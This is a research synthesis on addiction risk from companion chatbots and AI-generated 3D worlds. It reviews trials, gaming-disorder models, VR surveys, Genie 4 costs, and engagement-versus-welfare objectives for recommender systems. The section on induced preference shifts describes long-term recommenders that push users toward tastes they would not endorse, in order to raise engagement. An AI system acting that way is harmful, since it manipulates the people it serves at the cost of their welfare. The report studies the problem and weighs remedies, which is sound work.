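An earlier trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had people either chat daily with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or social health, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The purpose of the system seems to matter. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used an AI built to support well-being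 became less lonely over a semester, and did so faster than a control group.

The longer studies are observational. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the role-play and companion platform Character.ai and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had quit. People who remained more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The links were weak, and the second survey measured involvement, contact and well-being at the same time, so loneliness could have led to the chatbot use. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes another year-long study, of more than 2,000 people, which found no sign that talking to chatbots relieves loneliness.

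### Role-play and self-described addiction

Trials of ordinary adults include few people in serious trouble. To study such people, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users described their own addictive use, and identified three patterns. The "genie" in the title refers to getting exactly what one wants with almost no effort, which the researchers consider the attraction common to all three.

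| Pattern | Entries | What the user does | Commonest background factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist role-play | 125 | Lives in stories and characters created with the chatbot | Maladaptive daydreaming (22 of 45) |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Treats the chatbot as a partner, friend or relative | Loneliness (23 of 40) |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Asks questions compulsively | Too few to say |

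The role-play pattern is the closest to a generated world. Its users often mentioned that they could customize everything and never ran out of story. The paper reports maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life, in 49% of these cases, but that is a share of only the 45 entries that mentioned any background factor. It is 18% of all 125 entries. The true figure could be higher than either, because people don't list everything about themselves in a post. Several users said that chatbots had made an old habit of daydreaming much more vivid, so for them the technology may have worsened an existing problem.

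These data don't measure how common addiction is. The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so they left out everyone who uses the same apps happily, and nobody knows how many users the 334 entries represent. The entries could come from a population in which one person in fifty has trouble, or one in fifty thousand. The proportions among the three patterns also depend on which forums the researchers searched.

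Of the 79 entries that rated a way of quitting, 28 concerned simply cutting down or stopping, often by deleting the app. This helped in 13 cases. Substitutes helped more often. Other creative outlets and hobbies, such as writing, drawing or role-playing with people, helped in 18 of 19 cases, mainly among role-players. Making real connections helped all four companion users who tried it but none of the three role-players. These numbers are very small, and people who found something that worked may be more likely to post about it. Still, the results suggest that someone who misses the stories needs a different replacement from someone who misses the company.

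### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Some researchers reject the term "addiction". Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, who argue that studies of "ChatGPT addiction" offer too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. The objection is serious because a diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impairment.

Shen and colleagues reply that among the 197 entries that described symptoms, 63 reported conflict with other parts of life, such as lost sleep or neglected schoolwork, and 45 reported failed attempts to cut back. The most common symptom was preoccupation, in 109 entries, which a happy enthusiast could also report. The researchers found no clear sign that users needed more and more time, but some opened more conversations or used chatbots for more purposes.

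The reply shows that some people believe chatbots have damaged their lives, and there is little reason to doubt most of them. But no clinician examined anyone, and many posters described other problems as well, so the reply does not establish a distinct disorder. Evidence is scarce partly because few people have looked for it. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the technical documents of leading AI developers from 2022 to 2025 covered addiction and similar harms far less than offensive content or misuse. Neither side has tested whether a chatbot's design adds to the harm.

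### A first look at generated 3D worlds

*From Prompts to Worlds* (Pyae, 2026) studied 24 adults who used Marble, a commercial product that turns a written description into a 3D environment. Unlike Genie 4, Marble finishes the environment before the user enters it. Participants described any world they liked, explored it with a mouse and keyboard, and revised it until they were satisfied or wanted to stop.

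Participants felt immersed only some of the time. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of being in the world 3.9 on average. They gave higher ratings for having felt present at moments (4.2) than for the world seeming a stable place (3.3). A scene that matched what someone had imagined could be briefly convincing, until a missing detail or clumsy controls broke the effect.

Pyae uses "engagement" to mean self-reported interest and absorption, not measured use. Participants scored 3.8 out of 5 for wanting to continue, but only 3.2 for losing track of time. Engagement was not significantly related to immersion, although with 24 people the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative correlation to a strong positive one.

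The persistence is also less impressive than it sounds, because it was observed in a single session of 30 to 45 minutes. Everyone was new to the product, was paid and had a researcher watching. Curiosity could easily explain all of it, and nobody checked whether participants wanted to come back the next week.

Participants spent much of each session waiting. Marble usually took 8 to 16 minutes to produce a world, so generating three could take the whole session. Some participants grew sleepy or frustrated, and at least one had to stop after running out of credits. These delays gave people repeated chances to leave. Real-time generation removes the wait, though Genie 4's sessions still end every minute or two.

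## What the gaming evidence predicts for generated worlds

Studies of today's generated worlds mostly record short, awkward sessions, so they can't show how a mature product would affect people. Surveys of gaming disorder are a better starting point because they estimate how fast adolescents develop the disorder and recover from it. A simple model uses those two rates to calculate the share of people affected in the long run. Estimating how much generated worlds would change either rate is much harder, and the evidence comes from puzzle games, virtual reality and the price of running Genie 4.

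### A model with two rates

If incidence i and persistence r stay the same every year, a prevalence of P becomes rP + i(1 − P) the next year, as in the German surveys. It stops changing when as many people enter the affected group as leave it, which happens at

P* = i / (1 + i − r)

Busch and colleagues estimated an incidence of 2.6% and a persistence of 22.7% for the last interval in the German panel. With these rates, the model gives a prevalence of 0.026 / 0.799, or 3.3%, compared with the 3.9% found in the survey. Between 2021 and 2022, incidence was 3.9% and persistence was about 31%, which give a prevalence of 5.3%, compared with 6.1% in the survey.

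The model underestimates prevalence both times, probably in part because the prevalence figures cover ages 10 to 17, while the two rates include participants up to 23, and older participants were less likely to develop the disorder. The surveys were six or twelve months apart, so the rates are only roughly yearly.

This is a weak check because the same survey supplied both the rates and the prevalence. Predicting a later year is a harder test. Starting from the 3.4% that the German insurer reported for 2024, the model predicts 3.3% for 2025, but the insurer found 4.5%. Chance could explain the gap, but the model did not predict a rise.

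The prevalence the model predicts also depends heavily on which studies supply its rates. Busch and colleagues list other studies with incidence between 6% and 11.7%. With a persistence of 44%, about the pooled one-year estimate, those figures imply that 10% to 17% of adolescents have the disorder, more than most surveys find. The studies with high incidence probably used looser cutoffs or counted more false cases. The model is therefore more useful for comparing scenarios than for forecasting prevalence.

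### If more people fall in, or fewer climb out

The scenarios below are illustrations that start from the latest German rates. No study suggests that generated worlds would double incidence. A persistence of 60% is well above the pooled estimate for gaming, though some studies have reported higher figures.

| Scenario | Incidence | Persistence | Average episode | Prevalence after one year | Prevalence once settled |
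|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest German rates | 2.6% | 22.7% | 1.3 years | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Twice as many new cases | 5.2% | 22.7% | 1.3 years | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Slower recovery | 2.6% | 60% | 2.5 years | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Both | 5.2% | 60% | 2.5 years | 7.0% | 11.5% |

Slower recovery would raise prevalence about as much as doubling the number of new cases, because prevalence is roughly the number of new cases multiplied by how long each one lasts. With persistence r, the average episode lasts 1 / (1 − r) years, so raising persistence from 22.7% to 60% nearly doubles its length. The effect grows as persistence rises, and at 80%, episodes would last five years and prevalence would settle at 11.5% even with no increase in new cases. A generated world that was no more attractive than today's games but harder to leave could therefore be as harmful as a more attractive one, although most worries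 about these worlds concern how attractive they will be.

Doubled incidence and slower recovery can produce the same prevalence but hurt people differently. If every unaffected child faced the same risk each year, about 19% would develop the disorder at least once in eight years at the current incidence, and about 35% if incidence doubled. Both figures are too high if many "new" cases are relapses. Slower recovery would affect fewer children than doubled incidence, but each for about two and a half years. That is long enough for someone to miss out on a school qualification, which is closer to the kind of harm that is hard to reverse.

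The scenarios also assume that everyone is exposed. If only 30% of adolescents used generated worlds and incidence doubled just among those users, overall incidence would rise to about 3.4% and prevalence would settle near 4.2%. In a national survey, that increase would be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

The model covers only the disorder, so it leaves out milder overuse and effects on whole groups, such as the estimated fall in young men's working hours.

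### Do people tire of a world that never runs out?

Most players eventually quit any given game, though endless content might change that. In *The Physics of Fun*, Reguera, Colomer-de-Simón and colleagues (2019) studied how players quit, using data from King, which makes the puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga* and employed three of the six researchers. For two years, they followed 11.8 million people who had installed the game on Facebook in the first week of 2014.

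In their model, two clocks start when a player reaches level n. One runs until the player passes the level, and the other until the player gets bored or frustrated and quits for good. Whichever runs out first decides what happens. Both are measured in attempts, and both get longer as the player advances:

average attempts to pass ∝ n<sup>β</sup>, average attempts before quitting ∝ n<sup>α</sup>

The chance of quitting at level n is roughly the first divided by the second, so it changes in proportion to n<sup>β − α</sup>. In *Candy Crush*, α was about 1.1, and β ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across the games studied. Players who have come far rarely quit at any particular level. If β is 0.3, the chance of quitting at level 100 is only about a sixth of the chance at level 10.

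Whether every player eventually quits depends on how fast that chance shrinks. If α − β is 1 or less, the chances add up without limit and everyone eventually quits. If it is more than 1, their sum is finite, and some players never quit as long as the game never runs out of levels. Reguera and colleagues found that all the games they analyzed were just below this threshold.

This looks alarming for generated worlds, which could supply the endless content that the second case requires. But crossing the threshold slightly would do very little. The model's formula for the share who never leave is

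S<sub>∞</sub> = exp(−b / [a(α − 1 − β)])

where a and b set the initial sizes of the two clocks. With the values that Reguera and colleagues used in their simulations, the share is about 0.1% when α is 0.1 above the threshold, 4% when it is 0.2 above and 51% when it is 1 above. A designer would have to make the game much more absorbing as it went on, and simply adding material would not do that. In the same model, a long run of levels with equal quitting rates adds nothing to how long people keep playing on average. A thousand more castles of the same kind would presumably bore people about as fast as the first few did.

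Reguera and colleagues interpret the growing patience as "happy-get-happier", meaning that playing makes people like the game more. But the same pattern could appear if some people liked the game from the beginning and others didn't. The second group would leave early, and the remaining players would look more and more devoted even if nobody's feelings had changed. The model treats all players as identical, and its close fit to the observed quitting doesn't rule out this explanation because its quitting rates come from the same data. The distinction matters here because a product can create new cases of compulsive play by deepening attachment, but not by merely sorting people.

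The pattern may extend beyond puzzle games. *Playtime Measurement with Survival Analysis* (2017) describes a study that fitted a Weibull distribution to the total playtimes of six million players across more than 3,000 Steam games. Reguera and colleagues derive the same family of curves for games below the threshold. Weibull curves can fit many kinds of data, so this is only weak support.

Quitting a game is also different from recovering, because someone with gaming disorder can drop one title and start another the same evening. Still, a player who finishes or tires of a game has to find, buy and learn the next one, and some people probably stop at that point. A generated world could remove that break. A user bored with a castle could type "space station" and continue in the same product, which would keep whatever it had learned about them. If endless content does harm, it seems more likely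 to do so by removing these breaks, and so prolonging gaming disorder, than through sheer quantity.

### What other players contribute

Many people return to a game because their friends are there. A player whose team needs a healer at eight o'clock, for example, has a reason to log in that has little to do with the game's quality. *Time to Think "Meta"* (2023), a review of virtual worlds and mental health, cites a survey of 672 players of online role-playing games in which intensive play was associated with a welcome sense of social obligation, among other experiences.

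People can spend a long time on social platforms in virtual reality (VR). In *Health and Behavioral Characteristics of Metaverse Users in Japan*, a survey of 417 people who mostly used VRChat, over half said they spent three hours or more per session. VRChat's users meet as animated characters in worlds that other users have built, so the attraction is largely one another's company. The survey had no comparison group of solitary users, and people who answer a questionnaire about such platforms are probably keen on them. VRChat also has a modest number of users. According to *Metaverse dependency as a psychosomatic risk of immersive platforms* (2026), it peaked at 73,791 simultaneous users in January 2026, though its full user base is probably much larger.

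Generated worlds don't currently offer the company of other players, which should make them easier to leave. *World Models* (2026), an essay by the games investment firm Bitkraft, predicts a technical solution for shared worlds within two or three years and a working business in five or more. It also argues that generation probably wouldn't improve competitive games, because players enjoy mastering a map that stays the same.

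But other people also make players stop. Friends go to bed, teams break up, and a match can't start without opponents. A private world is always available. The loss of company probably makes the product less attractive to people with busy social lives, but it may be the main appeal for those who play to avoid people, who are also the most likely to develop a problem. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The best test would randomly assign players to the same game with or without its multiplayer features and follow them long enough to see who had trouble stopping.

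### What happened with virtual reality

VR is a useful precedent because people made similar predictions about it. *The Dual Impact of Virtual Reality* (Bojic, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) lists immersion, interactivity, real-time access and personalization as addictive features of social media, and examines them in VR through a literature review and content analysis. Generated worlds have the first three to some degree, and developers could easily add personalization. If such features multiplied the risk of addiction, the effect should already be visible among VR users.

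Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2022), in *Hooked on the metaverse?*, surveyed 754 adults from VR groups on Facebook and Reddit, who used VR for an average of 13.4 hours a week. They adapted a seven-item questionnaire on game addiction, with answers from "never" to "very often", and applied three cutoffs.

| Who counts as addicted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least "sometimes" on all seven items | 13 | 1.7% |
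| At least "often" on four or more | 31 | 4.1% |
| At least "sometimes" on four or more | 153 | 20.3% |

They conclude that VR is about as addictive as ordinary games, partly because the two lower figures resemble the 2–3% that meta-analyses find for gaming disorder. That comparison understates the rate among people who play ordinary games, because the meta-analyses include people who never play, while everyone in this survey used VR. A fairer comparison is with an earlier study they cite of 1,420 gamers, which found 3.6% with the strictest cutoff and 44.5% with the loosest. By that comparison, VR users had fewer problems than gamers did. Differences in recruitment could account for this, but a sample of enthusiasts who post about their hobby should, if anything, overstate the problem.

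A blog post titled *VR is 44% more addictive than flat gaming (according to a study)* (2022) reports the opposite result. The 44% figure is hard to use without knowing the cutoff behind it, given that Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann's figures vary twelvefold within one sample. A larger analysis, *Analysis and prediction of addiction among virtual reality users* (He, Yu and Zhang, 2025), doesn't settle the matter either, because its respondents are probably the same people who took the 2022 survey. It used data on 1,164 people from VR groups on Facebook and Reddit, exactly the number who started that survey.

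In the 2022 survey, people who felt more strongly that their virtual body was their own were more likely to count as addicted under all three cutoffs, even after adjustment for hours of use. This result favors the pessimists, since better headsets could strengthen that feeling. But the survey measured the feeling with a single question, at the same time as the symptoms, so compulsive use may have come first and strengthened the feeling. A generated world on an ordinary screen would also produce less of this feeling.

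People who mainly used social platforms were less likely to count as addicted than those who mainly played VR games, but only under the strictest of the three cutoffs, where the model included just 13 addicted people. This is at most weak evidence that company protects people.

VR's history is therefore evidence against the idea that immersion alone greatly raises the risk. It provides little evidence about personal tuning or endless content, because the VR products of 2022 offered little of either. Headsets are also tiring and inconvenient, which may have protected users in a way that a phone would not.

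### Two minutes at six dollars a minute

For now, price and session length rule out the worst scenarios. Google opened Genie 4 to outside developers on November 19 (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). The Chinese outlet Phoenix Tech (2026) calculated from Google's published rates that generating a world costs developers about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour. German adolescents who game at least weekly averaged 103 minutes a day in 2025, which would cost about $620 at this price.

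Google's own costs may be lower, and prices for AI usually fall. To reach ten cents an hour, the price would have to drop by a factor of about 3,600, which would take nearly 12 years if it halved every year but less than four if it fell tenfold every year. Bitkraft considers cost one of four obstacles to a successful consumer game. The other three are that generated worlds stay consistent only briefly, are hard to share and give players nothing to do. It compares current products to walking simulators that give people no reason to come back the next day. Bitkraft would profit from a boom in such games, which makes its skepticism about today's products somewhat more credible. It expects worlds that adapt to a player's history within roughly three to ten years, but those dates are guesses.

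The two-minute cap also limits persistence. According to Phoenix Tech, a session looks best in its first 45 to 90 seconds, and nobody can re-enter a world after the session ends, so users lose nothing by leaving. But these are engineering limits, and companies have strong reasons to remove them.

Fading novelty will probably protect users for longer. In the British companion trial, the more engaging chatbots lost over half of their lead within twenty sessions. If generated worlds follow the same course, a burst of early use will be a poor predictor of use in later years. But average use can fall while a small group keeps playing, as the *Candy Crush* data show, and the disorder would be found in that group.

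Personal tuning is the hardest difference to assess. Company experiments show gains in use that range from trivial to large, and no study has measured its effect on gaming disorder. Still, there is reason to expect it to affect how long the disorder lasts. Software that predicts who is about to quit, as Electronic Arts' matchmaking did, concentrates on keeping those players. Most of them are only bored, but for someone with gaming disorder, quitting may be the start of recovery. A system that counts only return visits cannot distinguish between these cases.

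### Results that would count against each scenario

In the optimistic scenario, generated worlds leave both rates roughly where they are, as VR seems to have done. In the pessimistic one, both rise as in the last row of the scenario table. We can't tell from today's products which is more likely, because both sides would expect nobody to develop a disorder from two-minute visits.

The pessimistic scenario would be wrong if generated worlds became cheap, lasted for hours, adapted to each user and attracted many adolescents, yet those adolescents developed gaming disorder no more often than similar adolescents who played ordinary games, and recovered as quickly. The optimistic scenario would be wrong if a fair comparison showed that users clearly developed the disorder more often or recovered more slowly. Google has a waitlist for Genie 4, and if it admitted people in random order, researchers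 could compare those who got in early with those still waiting, much as economists did with the Japanese console lotteries.

Such a study would need about 870 unaffected people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of incidence from 2.6% to 5.2%. Detecting a rise in persistence from 22.7% to 60% would take only about 24 affected people per group, but finding them would mean screening more than 700 people per group. If persistence rose only to 40%, the study would need about 110 affected people per group, which would mean screening well over 3,000 per group.

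Some signs should appear sooner. Genie 4 ends every session within two minutes, so users must repeatedly decide whether to start again. If curiosity drives most use, the share who restart within a minute should fall over the first few weeks. A steady or rising share, especially among people who have said they want to cut down, would be an early warning. Researchers could also ask users each morning how long they want to spend in generated worlds that day and compare the answers with the logs. A gap that widened over months would fit the pessimistic scenario better than a high but stable number of hours would.

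Annual prevalence surveys would detect a slowdown in recovery later than a rise in new cases. If new cases doubled, most of the resulting increase in prevalence would appear within a year. If recovery slowed instead, prevalence would rise only from 3.3% to 4.5% in the first year, a difference that chance could easily produce between two samples of 1,000. To detect slower recovery early, researchers would have to find people who already have a problem and check every few months whether they are recovering.

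## System objectives that would not reward capture

How much harm generated worlds do will depend partly on what developers reward their systems for. Rewarding minutes of use can leave users worse off even if the company means well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how, using a mathematical model of a company that wants its users to be happy but sees only what they do.

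### Two selves and two worlds

In the model, each person has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to what is on the screen and continues without thinking if it appeals. The reflective self judges what the time is worth, but can end the visit only when the impulsive self loses interest. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips or wish the host would take them away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

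Suppose a company can generate two worlds. World A is worth 1 per unit of time to the reflective self, and after each unit the user continues with probability 0.5. World B is worth only 0.2 per unit, but the user continues with probability 0.9. Other uses of the time are worth 0.5. If the probability of continuing is p, the average visit lasts 1 / (1 − p) units, which is 2 in World A and 10 in World B. The user's gain or loss from an average visit is

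welfare = time × (value per unit − value of other uses)

This gives 2 × (1 − 0.5) = +1 for World A and 10 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −3 for World B. A company that maximizes minutes would choose World B, although the user would be better off never entering it.

The published model also lets the user's interest run out during a visit. Its formulas are

average time = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

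Here v is the value of each unit while the user is still interested, W is the value of other uses of the time, and q is the chance that the user is still interested after another unit. In each formula, the first term covers the time the reflective self wants to spend, and the second covers the extra time spent only on impulse.

The example fits these formulas exactly if both worlds offer one enjoyable unit worth 2 and nothing of value afterward (v = 2, q = 0). The user then stays for one more unit on average in World A and nine more in World B. A visit of t units has a net value of 2 − 0.5t, which is negative for any visit longer than four units.

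| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Average visit | 2 units | 10 units |
| Total value of the visit | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the same time spent on other things | 1 | 5 |
| Welfare | +1 | −3 |
| Visits that are a net loss | 6% | 66% |

World B would attract users only if they misjudged it. In the full model, the reflective self also decides whether to enter and correctly predicts how long the visit will last, so it would refuse World B. If a company made World A gradually harder to leave, visits would lengthen until they averaged four units, when the user would gain nothing. If visits grew any longer, a user who predicted their length correctly would quit altogether, so engagement would rise steadily and then collapse. Real users may enter anyway, because they remember the good first unit better than the nine that followed or because they arrive without deciding to, for example through a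 link from a friend.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing the minutes people spend on a product can reduce their welfare in only two ways. The version with the most minutes of use may be harder to leave, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per minute, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A generated world could give people less per minute by putting a long walk between the interesting parts. If no version of a product is hard to leave and all versions are about equally valuable per minute, maximizing minutes comes close to maximizing welfare.

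### Asking whether the time was well spent

If people answered honestly, a survey after each visit would easily distinguish the two worlds, because 66% of visits to World B are a net loss, compared with 6% of visits to World A. But if the company asked only how much people enjoyed each minute and added up the answers, the worlds would tie at 2, because the total would not subtract the value of what users could have done instead. And if the company maximized minutes plus λ times welfare, World B would score 10 − 3λ and World A 2 + λ, so it would still build World B unless λ were above 2.

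Several companies now use surveys to help rank content. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The app asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer it less than 2% of the time, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. To keep data on clicks and viewing time from outweighing these answers, the team trained a separate part of the model on the answers and used it to adjust the main ranking.

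In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Time in the app also rose, by 0.4% and 0.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that the change brings sustained value to users, but a week of data can't show that. The change may well have improved the selection of videos, but someone can be satisfied with every video and still regret spending the evening on them. Kuaishou's users spend an average of more than two hours a day in the app, according to *SWIM* (2026). *SWIM*, published seven months later, describes another ranking change at the company, and its live evaluation uses only time in the app and seven-day retention.

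Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger gains. Meta asked Facebook users how well a video matched their interests, trained a model to predict the answers, and used the predictions to adjust how videos were ranked. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. However, a video can match someone's interests even when they would rather be asleep.

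In *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta team (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions and tried to predict whether people would come back the next day. Their model was right 78% of the time using only past behavior and similar data. Adding people's answers about whether a video had been worth their time left accuracy at 78%, while adding answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised it to 83%.

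Bakhshi and colleagues therefore recommend the question about returning, which makes sense if the goal is retention. For concerns about capture, the more relevant finding is that asking whether a video was worth the time added almost nothing to the behavioral data in predicting whether the person would return. This doesn't prove that people return regardless of value, because one video is a small part of a day and the behavioral data may already have contained some of the same information. But it suggests that a company can't assume return visits show whether people found the time worthwhile.

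### What other signals have achieved

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of industry practice. It draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and on published and leaked company experiments.

Companies have a lot to lose if they stop optimizing for engagement completely. In 2020 experiments, Facebook and Instagram showed some users posts in roughly chronological order. Over three months, these users spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The chronological feeds still had some filters, and the normal feeds they replaced also used signals other than predicted engagement, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement optimization. But they show that ranking can change time spent by much more than the fractions of a percent that companies usually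 report for single changes.

Adding other signals reduces engagement much less and can even increase it over time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook, by contrast, removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that judged either change by a two-week test would have made the wrong choice even for its own business.

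These changes have not visibly made people happier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after changing its ranking to favor "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them. As with the play logs, these averages could hide a large effect on a few people. Companies can also target such a group directly. YouTube researchers tested a recommender that reduced "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than for the average user.

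### Why retention can reward the wrong world

Rewarding return visits instead of minutes would favor World A if users understood how each world affected them, because they would avoid World B. This objective fails when users return out of habit. If someone visits World A on 15 days a month and World B on 25, World B scores higher on retention, even though it lowers the user's welfare by 75 units over the month while World A raises it by 15.

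Retention is also linked to time spent. Wang and colleagues found that Pinterest users returned sooner after longer sessions. Those whose session lasted more than 20 minutes came back a median of about 2.7 hours sooner than the others. They describe a chain in which deeper actions go with longer sessions, longer sessions with faster return, and faster return with retention. The data are observational, and enthusiastic users probably do all of these things more. But a company that trains on early signs of retention may unintentionally reward long sessions.

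Theoretical results are more encouraging for companies that value the future almost as much as the present. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) analyzes a system that first mixes popular items with niche ones and learns people's tastes from what they choose. For such companies, this approach comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and welfare. However, the system learns from choices, which in World B are a poor guide to what the user values.

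Companies could learn more from return visits by comparing them with session length. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if sessions get longer while fewer people choose to start one, the product has probably become harder to leave and less worthwhile. A company that looked only at the people who remained would see only that engagement was rising.

### Penalizing changes in what people want

A system rewarded over long periods can also gain by changing its users, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose judging every item by three sets of tastes. These are the user's current tastes, the tastes the user began with, and the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. In simplified form, the system maximizes the expected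 value of

Σ<sub>t</sub> [ x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub> + ν<sub>1</sub> (x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>0</sub>) + ν<sub>2</sub> (x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub><sup>random</sup>) ]

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the item the user picks at step t, and the u's are the three sets of tastes. Each product measures how well the item suits one set of tastes, and the ν's weight the second and third products. A system that turned a chess player into a slot-machine player could do well on the first term but would do badly on the other two.

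The researchers tested this on simulated users, giving all three terms equal weight.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system achieved the most engagement by pushing users toward tastes they would not have endorsed earlier. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower, but few companies would consider a 30% drop slight. The penalized system's high sum is also unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximize that sum.

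The simulation can't show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers designed it to reward manipulation. A real company would also have to predict its users' tastes from past behavior. When the researchers did this, they ranked the systems correctly but estimated the unpenalized one's score at 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. A company that made a similar error could conclude that a harmful system was acceptable.

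The penalty does not address a single evening in World B, because the user can leave with the same tastes as before. The method infers tastes from choices, so someone who continues nine times out of ten would appear to love the world. The penalty would be more useful against gradual change, such as when a new user continues with probability 0.5 and the same user continues with probability 0.9 a year later. For generated worlds, the baseline could be worlds made without access to the user's history.

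A penalty on all change would also discourage welcome changes, such as a person discovering through a generated garden that they like growing vegetables. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and treat unfamiliar changes as suspect until someone has looked into them.

### Limits, breaks and goals that users set

A time limit doesn't require an estimate of what the user wants. If every visit had to end after two units, the average visit to World B would last 1.9 units instead of 10. If all the enjoyment comes in the first unit, the user's loss of 3 becomes a gain of about 1. If World B is equally dull throughout, the user still loses about 0.6. The company would still prefer World B, because visits to World A would average 1.5 units, but it would gain much less from building it. These results hold only if the user can't start again, as Genie 4's users can when a session ends.

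Breaks are milder and can also reveal what kind of world a company has built. Suppose one unit in ten were a pause with no pull on the impulsive self. The chance of continuing would fall from 0.9 to 0.81 in World B and from 0.5 to 0.45 in World A. The average visit would shrink by almost half in World B, from 10 units to 5.3, but only from 2 to 1.8 in World A. If a short pause makes many people leave, they were probably staying on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using breaks as evidence in this way, and point out that autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, should have the opposite effect. In August 2025, OpenAI planned to add break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, The Decoder reported. A reminder that people learn to dismiss without reading would have less effect than the pauses in the example above.

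Users could also set the goal themselves, which gives the decision to the reflective self if they do so before the session starts. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from the answers. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time, preferred the ordinary feed 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time.

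It isn't obvious what to ask people about. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes reordering feeds by users' answers to a survey of their personal values, but warns that what people want to see may differ from the values they hold. Someone who values humility may still enjoy watching boastful people. The method reordered only posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had already selected, so it couldn't add posts that the ranking had left out.

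Few people use such controls unless they are on by default. An internal Meta document, quoted in a court case and cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reported that 0.72% of people hid "like" counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A limit that was on by default would therefore reach far more users than one they had to find in a menu, even if they could switch it off. Generated worlds have an advantage here because users already describe what they want in words. Someone who types "a quiet harbor at dusk" could add "and bring me home at ten", provided the system gave both requests equal weight.

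### Who pays, and for what

How a company earns money affects which of these objectives it can afford. Suppose advertising brings in 3 cents per unit of time and computing costs 1 cent. After computing costs, the company earns 4 cents from an average visit to World A and 20 cents from one to World B. With a flat subscription, its income is the same however long people stay, but computing for an average visit costs 2 cents in World A and 10 cents in World B. As long as users keep subscribing, the company makes more money when they leave early.

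Charging by the hour, like advertising, gives the company an incentive to keep users longer, but users see a price. The price might make them think more carefully before entering. Those who stay on impulse anyway lose money as well as time.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) models the choice between advertising and subscriptions for AI systems that answer questions. In the model, a company should show an advertisement only if the immediate income exceeds the long-term value of keeping the user happy without one. Competition makes advertisements less attractive because users can easily go elsewhere. In simulations, companies that relied heavily on advertising earned more at first but lost users and gained fewer subscribers, and removing the advertisements later did not fully undo the damage.

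This makes subscriptions look safer for users, but in the same framework, free users subscribe once they have enough experience with the product, so the company benefits from raising their use until then. The framework also doesn't distinguish between people who stay because they are satisfied and people who stay out of habit. A subscriber who plays compulsively and never cancels is expensive to serve but still profitable if computing is cheap enough.

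Generated worlds are still expensive to run, and long sessions in Genie 4 would probably cost Google far more than subscribers pay. Google therefore has a strong reason to keep visits short, but that reason will weaken as costs fall. It could also weaken if Google began selling advertisements or virtual goods inside the worlds.

### What companies say, and how outsiders can check

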